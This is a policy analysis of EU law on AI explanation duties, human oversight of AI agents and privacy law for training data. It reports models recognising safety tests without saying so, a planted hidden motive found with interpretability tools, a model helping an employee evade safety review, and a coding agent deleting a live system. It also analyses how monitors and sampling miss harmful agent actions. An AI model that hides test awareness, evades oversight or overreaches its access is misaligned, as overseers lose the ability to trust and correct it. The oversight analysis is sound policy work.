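A month after Rost's study, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from the AI developer Anthropic, reported progress on the problem of models that adapt to tests, which Rost thought access to their internals would not solve. The paper describes a tool that translates a model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes while processing text, into ordinary sentences. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to an accurate reconstruction.

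Anthropic used the tool on its Claude models during safety tests. In a test of whether a model would take destructive actions while writing code, 16 per cent of the descriptions showed signs that the model had identified it as a test, although the model never wrote this down. The figure was 26 per cent on a popular set of programming problems and below 1 per cent in real conversations with users who had agreed to share their data. In another exercise, investigators looked for a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model, and found it 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the tool and less than 3 per cent without it.

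With the right tool, an overseer who has access to a model's internals can find some of what its behaviour conceals. Rost's line between problems that disclosure can and cannot solve may therefore move as tools improve. But an investigator who fails at least 85 per cent of the time cannot certify that a model has no hidden motive. Anthropic also warns that the tool's descriptions are sometimes wrong, and that it is too expensive to run over every part of a long transcript. An agent that works for several days produces a very long transcript.

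Karvonen and colleagues tested the same kind of tool, along with two others, on behaviour that nobody had planted. They asked an AI investigator to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change a model's answer. The investigator did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. The descriptions usually mentioned the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but when the feature did cause the behaviour, they said so in only 0.6 per cent of cases. Three of the four researchers had helped develop Anthropic's tool, which makes the negative result more credible. The team used fairly small open models and did not let the investigator alter the models' internals, so other methods may do better.

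A refused applicant needs the kind of causal link that these descriptions lacked. She wants to know whether the missed payment caused the refusal, and learning that the model had represented both would not tell her.

### Do explanation duties pay for better tools?

Defenders of a legal duty to explain can reply that it is worth having even if today's explanations are poor, because it creates customers for anyone who can make models easier to understand. The resulting research could later help people oversee much more capable systems.

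The reply is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Anthropic's account of its tool lists safety audits and fixing faults as uses. For instance, it says the tool helped researchers find the training data that made an early version of Claude sometimes answer English questions in other languages. The account does not mention requests for explanations from people refused loans. A company has good commercial reasons to find out why its product goes wrong, whatever the law requires.

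The law also steers spending away from tools that look inside models. The Court of Justice asks for a short account that an ordinary person can use, and a lender can produce one without examining the model's internals. The duty in Article 86 falls on the deployer, which often rents its model and cannot access its activations. Lenders will mostly buy tools that rank inputs by their influence on a single prediction, and those tools failed when applied to AI agents in Chaduvula and colleagues' comparison.

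The better argument for the reply is that counterfactual testing serves both purposes. A refused applicant asks whether the decision would have been different without her missed payment. Karvonen and colleagues asked the same kind of question about thousands of model answers, and their method needs only the ability to run the model again. In one investigation, they traced a model's willingness to help an employee evade safety review and legal oversight to a single instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". The behaviour disappeared when they removed that instruction. A regulator that learned to demand such tests for credit decisions could also demand them for more dangerous behaviour.

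For that to happen with agents, legislators would have to require developers and deployers to save an agent's starting conditions, instructions and tools, and to let an investigator rerun important parts of its work in a safe copy of the original environment. Neither the GDPR nor Article 86 of the AI Act clearly contains such a duty.

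## Does a human in the loop still protect anyone?

A refused applicant who cannot get a useful explanation can still ask for a person to review her case. This safeguard, usually called a "human in the loop", appeals to lawmakers because having a person check a machine's proposals seems to suit any technology. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes it as the emerging default in American policy on government AI, from the White House's national framework to new state bills. Human review helps only if the reviewer can recognise a mistake in time and has the power to change the result.

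### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan or a job normally counts. The idea goes back to a 1978 French law, and the EU adopted a version in 1995.

An organisation may still automate such a decision if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, express their view and contest the decision.

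Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, a company cannot escape the article by having an employee merely press a button after each automated refusal. The employee must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. An Amsterdam appeal court applied a similar standard to Uber in 2023. Uber's software had flagged drivers for suspected fraud, and staff had reviewed the flags before the company closed the drivers' accounts. The court found this review little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge its reviewers had.

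The Court of Justice went further in December 2023 in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (C-634/21). SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates how likely a person is to repay and sells the score to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA what her score was based on. It gave her the score and an outline of its method, but withheld the rest as a trade secret. It also argued that only the lender had made a decision.

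The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The judges reasoned that without this reading, the law would have a gap. The lender could say its loan officer made the decision, while the agency, which alone knew the scoring method, could say it had made no decision. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains.

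The judgment should stay useful as AI improves, because it depends on how people use a system rather than how it works. An inspector can count how often a loan officer departs from the score or an agent's recommendation. If the officer almost never does, the decision still falls under Article 22 despite the officer's presence.

But an officer who agrees with an excellent system for good reasons will have a low override rate, and so will one who never opens the file. To tell them apart, an employer could add some deliberately wrong recommendations to the queue and see how many the officer rejects. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

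Article 22 also offers little protection against a human reviewer who is bad at the job. If a bank's officer has full authority and reads every file but misses most of the errors, the decision is still not solely automated, so the applicant has no right under Article 22 to another review.

### Three versions of a new Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22, in a data law bill separate from the one that delayed the AI Act. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objects that this would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The three permitted grounds would remain. The larger practical change is that a company could call automation "necessary" for a contract even if a person could make the decision just as well, which is hard to do at present.

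The member states, negotiating in the Council of the European Union, went back to the older structure. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed this in March. The Council's April explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a "prohibition with limited exemptions", and its draft of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again opens with the person's right not to be subject to an automated decision.

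Both Council drafts still keep the Commission's point about contracts in a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the front of an EU law. Under the May wording, a company may automate a decision even if a human could also make it. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, so a loan applicant might notice little difference between the Council's drafts and the Commission's.

Parliament has not settled its position. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June. The report largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The wording may still change a good deal. *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy group noyb, covers more than 1,000 amendments to the bill's privacy provisions.

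The Council agreed its negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026 (Council of the European Union, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Rudl expects Parliament's position in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026), and negotiations between the institutions cannot start before then (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

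The Commission's and Council's texts would both still let an applicant demand human review of an automated refusal. The dispute is mainly about how many decisions must involve a person from the start. A broader contract exception would let the lender's agent refuse thousands of people on its own, with a human reviewing only the refusals that applicants contest.

### What Article 14 asks of designers

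Article 14 of the AI Act puts duties on the provider. It must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output
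- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system with a stop button, or something similar, that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 14's requirements concern what overseers are able to do. The article sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch, and providers do not have to show that overseers in real workplaces ever override the system.

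Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find a further weakness in the deployer's duties. The provider may build oversight into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The deployer must appoint competent, trained people with enough authority, monitor the system, and suspend it if serious risks appear. But Gardhouse and her colleagues see no clear duty to carry out the provider's more complex measures, though a court might find one in the deployer's general obligation to follow the instructions for use. Until a court does, it is unclear how much oversight the law requires from the organisation closest to the system's work.

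A company that builds a loan agent must help its customers interpret the agent and detect its failures, which is hard when the company knows little about the model it rents. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists loss of control as a systemic risk and treats a model's ability to evade oversight as a source of risk. But according to Gardhouse and colleagues, the code does not describe emergency stops or oversight procedures for agents.

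In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, an article for a general audience, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) argue that Article 14 treats oversight mainly as a matter of human attention, whereas controlling an agent depends more on technical tools such as automatic logs and detectors of unusual behaviour. This is a little harsh, since the Act requires logs elsewhere, but it does not specify who or what should read them as fast as an agent works. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the technical standards for high-risk systems to explain how to meet Article 14 with an autonomous agent. The high-risk rules have been postponed to December 2027, which leaves some time to do this.

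### How often people catch the machine's mistakes

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some prohibited fully automated decisions, some required that officials keep their discretion, and some required "meaningful" human input. All of them depended on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively, but Green concluded from the experimental research that people mostly cannot. They follow bad advice and reject good advice, and their prejudices influence which advice they reject.

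Green also objects on political grounds that an oversight rule can make a faulty tool look acceptable, and that when the tool fails, the agency can blame the caseworker who was supposed to be checking it. He proposed shifting the burden of proof to agencies, which would have to show by experiment that their form of oversight works, and then get public approval, before adopting an algorithm. Green reviewed rules and earlier studies, so his survey does not show how often overseers failed in the agencies those rules covered.

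In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 per cent of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 20 per cent correctly, and even the most experienced managed only 46 per cent.

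In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight, the safeguard on which the AI Act relies. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system that discriminated, others from one programmed to be fair. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice, so human oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Those advised by the fair system made less gender-biased choices, although the professionals' own biases still affected the results.

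In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI. The study is among the most relevant evidence on Article 14 because it tested people from the right professions on two of the uses the Act lists. It also suggests that money is better spent on making the system fair than on having someone oversee an unfair one.

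*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making decisions.

The result depended on whether people or the AI did the task better alone. In one experiment on classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. People who are good at a task seem to know when to trust the AI, while those who are worse at it than the AI often override it when it is right. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023,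 and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks.

Training is the usual remedy, and the AI Act requires it for overseers. In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its answers. Half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Their average diagnostic score was 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the doctors whose advice had no deliberate errors. The trial was small and had no untrained group for comparison, but it shows that much of the problem remained after a reasonable amount of training.

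Reviewers may also lose the skill that qualified them. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent in the months before its introduction to 22.4 per cent in the months after. The study was observational, so other changes in the clinics could have contributed. If the effect is real, the longer an AI works well, the less able its overseer will be to take over when it fails.

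### What is an override for when the AI is better?

*Building Medical Superintelligence*, a study Microsoft AI published in October 2026, compared the company's diagnostic system with general physicians on simulated cases, which both worked through by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from a medical journal, the AI was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

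Suppose one of these physicians supervised the AI on 100 of the hard cases, and the AI got 17 wrong. If she were right on 36 per cent of those 17, which is generous because they are probably the hardest, she could correct about 6. But she would also disagree with the AI on about 53 of the 83 cases it got right. Overriding it whenever she disagreed would reduce the number of correct answers from 83 to 36. To improve on the AI, she would need to recognise which disagreements were due to the AI's errors, and the experiments above suggest that people find this hard.

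An earlier trial, from 2024, had a similar result. Fifty American physicians diagnosed written cases, and those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those without it. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access.

A physician in a clinic can notice things that simulated cases leave out, such as that the patient is frightened or is not taking the pills listed on his chart. Overriding an AI system improves accuracy when the human knows something the system does not, perhaps even if the system reasons much better. A reviewer who sees only the same file as the AI lacks this advantage, and as systems improve, asking her to second-guess each answer will increasingly make the results worse.

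The case for human intervention after a refusal depends much less on the human's ability. If an applicant says that the bank recorded a missed payment by mistake, the officer has to listen, check the bank's records, correct the entry and have the authority to change the result. She does not have to predict repayment better than the AI. The AI could probably check the records faster, but it may have caused the mistake, so the applicant has good reason to want somebody else to look. The right to contest a decision should therefore still work well with more capable AI, as long as people can still check the disputed facts.

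Dignity is a separate reason to keep a human in the loop. Many people think nobody should lose a home or a job unless another person has considered the case and is prepared to answer for the result. A lower machine error rate doesn't weaken this reason. But it doesn't prove that a person must make the final judgment, because a patient with a rare disease may care much more about getting the right diagnosis than about who made it. A hearing before a human official who can use the AI's advice but must give her own reasons would satisfy much of the concern. If she always adopts the advice, the hearing becomes a symbolic gesture like the one the Amsterdam court found at Uber.

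A human override can also serve as an emergency brake. A person can stop a train without being a better driver than its computer, provided she notices that something is badly wrong and the train has a working emergency cord. Of the reasons for keeping a person involved, this one matters most if a system pursues the wrong goal, since a very capable system with the wrong goal would be more dangerous than a mediocre one. It is also the only one for which explaining individual decisions does not help much.

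### The arithmetic of checking agents

Even a reviewer who makes no mistakes may be unable to keep up with AI agents. Suppose a company runs 1,200 agents and each takes one action a minute, such as opening a file or sending an email. That is 72,000 actions an hour. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each can check 30 an hour, so checking everything would take 2,400 reviewers, two for every agent. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that oversight can cost so much that it defeats the purpose of using agents.

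The company could check a random 1 per cent of actions, or 720 an hour, with 24 reviewers. Suppose ten of all the actions in that hour are harmful and reviewers recognise 80 per cent of the harmful actions they see. The chance of catching any particular one is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. The chance of missing all ten is 0.992¹⁰, or about 92 per cent, so the reviewers have about an 8 per cent chance of catching at least one.

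| Share of actions checked | Reviewers | Chance of catching at least one of ten | Chance of catching all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24 | 8% | Almost zero |
| 10% | 240 | 57% | Almost zero |
| 50% | 1,200 | 99% | 0.01% |
| 100% | 2,400 | Almost 100% | 11% |

The last column matters if a single harmful action could be disastrous. Even with 2,400 reviewers, there would be a nearly 90% chance that at least one of the ten harmful actions gets through.

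The assumption that reviewers recognise 80 per cent is probably optimistic. In a study by Cohen and colleagues, volunteers answering logic questions corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors. Rare errors are even harder to catch. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching images for a target missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. In the example, one action in 7,200 is harmful. If reviewers recognised only 40 per cent, the chance of catching at least one with a 1 per cent sample would fall to about 4 per cent.

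Random checks are much better at catching common faults. If a flaw made 1 per cent of the agents' actions harmful, the same 24 reviewers would have a better than 99 per cent chance of noticing at least one example within the hour. Sampling is therefore a sensible way to look for a biased scoring rule, which affects many applicants, but it is unlikely to catch an agent that misuses a password once.

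### Where to put the people

With the same 24 reviewers, the company could require approval only for consequential actions, such as transferring money, deleting records or refusing a loan. If one action in 500 is consequential, there are 144 an hour, and the reviewers can spend ten minutes on each. This uses human attention far better than reviewing a random sample. It fails when the harm comes from many small steps that each look unimportant, or when the agent decides which steps to submit. The list of consequential actions should therefore be stored in the software that controls the agent's access, where the agent cannot change it.

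People can also start approving requests out of habit. In a 2026 article on a new mode for its coding agent, Anthropic reported that users approve 93 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests may well have been harmless, but a person who has approved the last fifty is unlikely to read the next one carefully. Limiting requests to higher-stakes actions would help.

Giving people the power to halt AI agents takes little staff time, since one person can watch many agents and intervene only when something looks wrong. Experienced users seem to move towards this kind of oversight. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent let it run without individual approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about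 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent, so they had not simply stopped paying attention.

Gardhouse and colleagues identify two limits to halting an agent. Someone must specify in advance what should trigger an automatic kill switch, which is difficult when an agent meets new situations. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, and no such state exists once the agent has emailed an applicant or sent a payment. Gardhouse and Oueslati give the example of Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which deleted a live system in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed access permissions that an employee had set too broadly. On either account, a stop button would have been little use after the deletion, while narrower permissions would have prevented it.

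Stopping an agent can also cause damage. Pausing the lender's agent delays some loans, while pausing one that balances an electricity grid might cut off a hospital. Article 14's phrase "safe state" assumes that designers have found such a state. For agents, finding one should mean dividing the work into steps that are reversible where possible, and requiring a person's approval before any irreversible step.

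The most direct way to deal with scale is AI-assisted review, in which a second AI reads every action and sends the suspicious ones to a person. In Anthropic's article, an AI reviewer of this kind wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of a small set of real cases in which the coding agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. At those rates, the company with 1,200 agents would get about 290 false alarms an hour, plus alerts for eight of the ten harmful actions. Ten people could check all the alerts at two minutes each. If they recognised 80 per cent of the harmful actions sent to them, they would stop six or seven of the ten harmful actions.

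That is far better than an 8 per cent chance of catching one, but the figures come from one coding agent that was not trying to avoid detection. The two AIs may also share blind spots. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found on one set of questions that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Reviewers would need to check samples of what the second AI lets through and test it with planted cases, for the same reason they would test a loan officer. The human overseer would then be supervising a monitoring system more than individual decisions. Article 14 describes a different job, though its wording is broad enough to allow this one.

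An appeal brings in a person only when somebody objects to a decision, so it stays practical however many decisions the agents make. But few people appeal. KFF, an American health policy organisation, examined refusals to approve treatment in advance under Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of public health insurance for older Americans. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12 per cent of the refusals in 2023, and more than 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least in part. People made many of these refusals, and the cases that reach an appeal are probably stronger than the rest. Still, the high success rate suggests that many patients who never appealed would have won.

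Regulators could make appeals more useful by requiring companies to publish how many succeed and, after each successful appeal, to look for other people affected by the same error. One applicant's complaint about a wrongly recorded payment could then lead to corrections for hundreds of others.

A workable arrangement for the lender would combine these methods. The agent would collect documents without individual checks, a second AI would monitor it for unusual actions, an officer would approve anything irreversible, and every refused applicant could appeal to a person with the power to change the result. But neither an appeal nor the right to an explanation helps someone who isn't an applicant but whose records the agent has copied.

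## Does privacy law give the public a hold on AI developers?

Privacy law does help the stranger whose records the lender's agent copied, because the GDPR protects anyone whose personal data an organisation handles. The lender must normally tell her within a month that it has her data. She can ask for a copy and, in many cases, have the data deleted. If the lender refuses, she can complain to the data protection authority, the independent public body that enforces privacy law in her country. That authority can order a company to stop using personal data altogether. Italy's authority used this power against ChatGPT more than a year before the AI Act entered into force.

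### What the law requires of training data

Personal data is any information about an identifiable living person, including what people have posted publicly. An organisation needs one of six legal bases to use it. A lender can usually rely on its contract with the applicant. A developer that copies billions of web pages has no contract with the people they mention and cannot ask them all for consent, so it usually relies on "legitimate interests". To use this basis, the developer must have a lawful and specific interest and must need the data to pursue it, and the effects on the people mentioned must not outweigh that interest. They also have a right to object.

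The GDPR's other main duties are easier to apply to a database than to a general-purpose model.

| Duty | In the lender's database | In a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation: no reuse for an incompatible purpose | Income figures collected for credit checks do not go to advertisers | An old forum post helps to train a product with no single purpose |
| Minimisation: only the data the purpose needs | The lender drops details that do not help to predict repayment | Developers often expect more text to produce a better model |
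| Access: a copy of the person's data | Staff search for her name | Staff can search the training files, but not the model itself |
| Erasure: deletion on a valid request | Staff delete her record | Deleting her from the files leaves the trained model unchanged |

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, tried to settle how these duties apply to AI. It did so in Opinion 28/2024, which Ireland's authority had requested. *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026) calls the opinion the first Europe-wide framework on the subject. The Board accepted that legitimate interests can justify training a model if the developer passes the test in its particular case. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, an authority may order it to delete the data or, where proportionate, the model.

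The Board also considered whether a trained model still contains personal data. It treats a model as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that somebody could obtain a person's data from it, deliberately or through ordinary use. If a model meets this test, the GDPR does not apply to its later operation, and even unlawful training need not prevent a company from using it. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to claim anonymity. Authorities need staff who can attack a model and extract what it has memorised, because they cannot check that claim by reading a privacy policy.

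### Why a model cannot easily forget

Training slightly adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, for each piece of text. A fact about one person is usually spread across many weights that the model also uses for other things, so there is no record to delete. The most reliable way to remove the fact is to delete the person's information from the training data and train the model again. If a training run costs $100 million, retraining every three months would cost $400 million a year.

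Companies can filter personal information out of a model's answers more easily than they can remove it from the model. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer when it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely said he had been to prison for bribery. A filter like this may satisfy someone in his position, but it also blocks harmless answers about anyone with the same name, and it doesn't remove what the model learned.

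Machine unlearning tries to change a model's weights so that the model behaves as if it had never seen certain data. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang and colleagues found that after unlearning with methods designed to keep the model useful, models retained on average 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. When the researchers compressed these models by storing each weight less precisely, a routine way to make models cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83 per cent.

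Rounding can cause this. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.48. If compression then rounds weights to one decimal place, both values become 0.5, and the change disappears.

Deeb and Roger had found a similar weakness in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed, then asked about others that nobody could guess from the first set. On these, the models recovered 88 per cent of their original accuracy. The retraining had not taught them those facts, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

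A more promising method is to put a model through unlearning and then train a second model to imitate it, so that the second does not learn what the first no longer shows. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee et al., 2025) found that a version of this method resisted recovery of the removed knowledge about as well as complete retraining on small, artificial tasks, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. A developer could do that occasionally, but not for every person who asks.

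An authority that orders a company to erase someone from a model should therefore specify the test the model must pass. Asking the chatbot a few questions would not be enough, because most of the methods above would pass that test but fail under a determined attack.

### How Italy stopped ChatGPT and lost its fine

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' data. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, temporarily banned OpenAI from handling the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked the service there. In April the authority offered to lift the ban if OpenAI met certain conditions. OpenAI made its privacy policy easier to find and gave Europeans a form to keep their data out of training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. OpenAI also introduced age checks, and it restored the service in Italy within weeks of the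 ban.

Few regulators have changed a major AI product so quickly. The Garante needed little technical skill to do it, because it could establish most of the problems by reading OpenAI's notices and asking what legal basis the company had for using personal data. The remedies also did not change the model's abilities.

The penalty came much later, in November 2024, when the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, alleging among other things that it had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis and had failed to report the March data breach. The Garante also ordered a six-month public information campaign. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court of first instance in Rome, annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law.

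The court's reason was jurisdiction. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a base in the EU deals mainly with the authority of the country where that base is. OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act. In February 2024, while the Italian case was under way, Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU base. The Garante referred the breaches it considered ongoing to Ireland and kept those it considered finished. The court held that it should have transferred all of them, because the case belongs to whichever authority is competent when the final decision is made.

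This rule is simple, and it prevents two authorities from claiming the same case. But *Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique by legal scholars, argues that Ireland may be unable to punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish base. If Ireland cannot punish it, no other authority can. A company under investigation in several countries could then defeat all the cases by opening an EU office shortly before the first fine. Countrywide, by contrast, still had a regulator after it switched in 2007.

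No other European authority had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch by the time of the judgment. In the same week, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million privacy fine against Amazon. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the rules, but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) describes the Italian result as procedural in form but equivalent in practice to a defeat on the merits.

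Authorities have achieved more by intervening before or during training. In June 2024 Ireland's authority persuaded Meta to pause plans to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta went ahead nearly a year later with improved notices, an easier way to object, and some identifying details removed from the data. In August 2024 the Irish authority applied to the High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train its chatbot, Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. The Cross-Border Data Forum credits these interventions with real changes but notes that settlements do not establish what the law requires of other companies.

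### DeepSeek in Rome, Berlin and Seoul

Italy acted even faster in 2025 against DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable R1 model had become popular around the world. According to the Garante's order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the authority sent DeepSeek questions on 28 January. The next day DeepSeek replied that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian stores and was not subject to the GDPR. On 30 January the authority banned it from processing the data of people in Italy. Officials had confirmed that the app was gone, but the website still worked and people with accounts could log in.

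*DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that the ban was still in force a year later. The ban could not recall the model, because DeepSeek had published R1's weights and anyone could run a copy on their own computers.

Berlin's data protection authority had less success. In May 2025, it asked DeepSeek to stop sending data to China or withdraw its app from German stores. When DeepSeek did not comply, the authority formally notified Apple and Google that the app was illegal content. The notices were not binding, and both companies kept the app available. Christakis and Raj think Berlin may also have relied on the wrong part of the GDPR, since the rules on transfers abroad do not cover a foreign company that collects data directly from its users.

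South Korea achieved the most. DeepSeek admitted to the Korean privacy regulator that it had neglected local law, and it suspended new downloads in February 2025. Inspectors found that it had been sending the full content of users' prompts to another Chinese company, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology. DeepSeek blocked these transfers, let users keep their prompts out of training, and accepted an order to delete the data it had already sent. New downloads resumed after ten weeks. In January 2026, European users still could not opt out of training.

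Christakis and Raj suggest that DeepSeek may have cared more about the Korean market than about any single European one. It also had reason to fear the Korean regulator, which had previously ordered the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data in a case involving the payment company Kakao Pay. But no national authority could do much about DeepSeek's growth elsewhere, and the threat of losing access to a market is weak against a developer that can do without it. DeepSeek's worldwide downloads rose by 960 per cent in the nine months after R1's release, and its market share was especially high in China, Belarus, Cuba and Russia.

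### The Council's plan to ease AI training

The EU may soon weaken the rules these interventions relied on. The bill that would amend Article 22 on automated decisions would also change the legal basis for AI training. The Commission's version added an article on using personal data for AI under legitimate interests and narrowed the definition of personal data.

The member states changed their minds about the article on AI. They rejected it in April 2026, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported, and their June compromise text still left out a legitimate-interest provision for AI, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Ireland, which hosts the European headquarters of many large technology companies, then took over the Council's presidency and proposed a new version, which the Council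 included as Article 88bis in the negotiating position it agreed on 21 October.

The Council kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. The Commission's version would have made it easier for a company to argue that pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, was not personal data when that company held it. The EU's data protection supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, had warned that the change would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The Council instead proposed rules on pseudonymisation, with guidance from the European Data Protection Board. White reports that the Council would also let companies train AI on sensitive data, subject to new safeguards.

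Ireland's minister for European affairs, Thomas Byrne, said the package was meant to lower compliance costs and support competitiveness and innovation. The Council says the provisions on AI training clarify the lawful grounds. The data protection bodies had said in February that no such addition was needed, according to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. If legislators kept it, the bodies wanted more transparency, a right to object and clearer rules on the legitimate-interest assessment.

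The privacy group noyb objects in *AI* (2026) that almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" would automatically become lawful, including the use of chats and posts from decades ago and of data about people who have never used an AI company's products. The article refers to the right to object and to companies' duty to put safeguards in place, but both already apply. noyb also expects large American companies to benefit most, because few European firms have as much data or money.

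*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* describes a somewhat narrower change. Training would still rest on the GDPR's existing article on legal bases. If so, authorities and courts might still be able to find that a particular company's interests do not outweigh people's rights. noyb's prediction is plausible but not certain. Even under the narrower change, the law would name AI training as an accepted purpose, so a developer in Meta's position would have less reason to pause when an authority asked.

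None of this is law yet, and the bill would affect more than AI companies. A November study by the European Trade Union Institute found that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data rights, according to netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* coverage (Turki, 2026). Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work.

### What privacy law can do about stronger systems

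Privacy law applies when data concerns people, regardless of what a model can do with it. Suppose a developer trains a model on licensed chemistry papers and computer code, with all personal details removed, and the model learns to design nerve agents and hack into power stations. The developer may still comply fully with the GDPR. Another developer could break the law by training a harmless spelling checker on stolen medical files.

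A data protection authority could still stop the first model if it became a public service, since almost any such service handles its users' personal data. But the authority would first have to find a breach of privacy law, and the company could resume the service once it had corrected the breach. The authority might have no grounds to act against a laboratory that used the model only internally and without personal data.

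The law covers surveillance much better, and the need for that protection grows as AI improves. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab and colleagues (2023) had language models guess traits such as location, income and sex from people's Reddit comments. The best model's first guess was right up to 85 per cent of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. A government or company with a capable model could profile millions of people from text they thought harmless. The GDPR applies to such inferences as well as to the original comments, however capable the model becomes.

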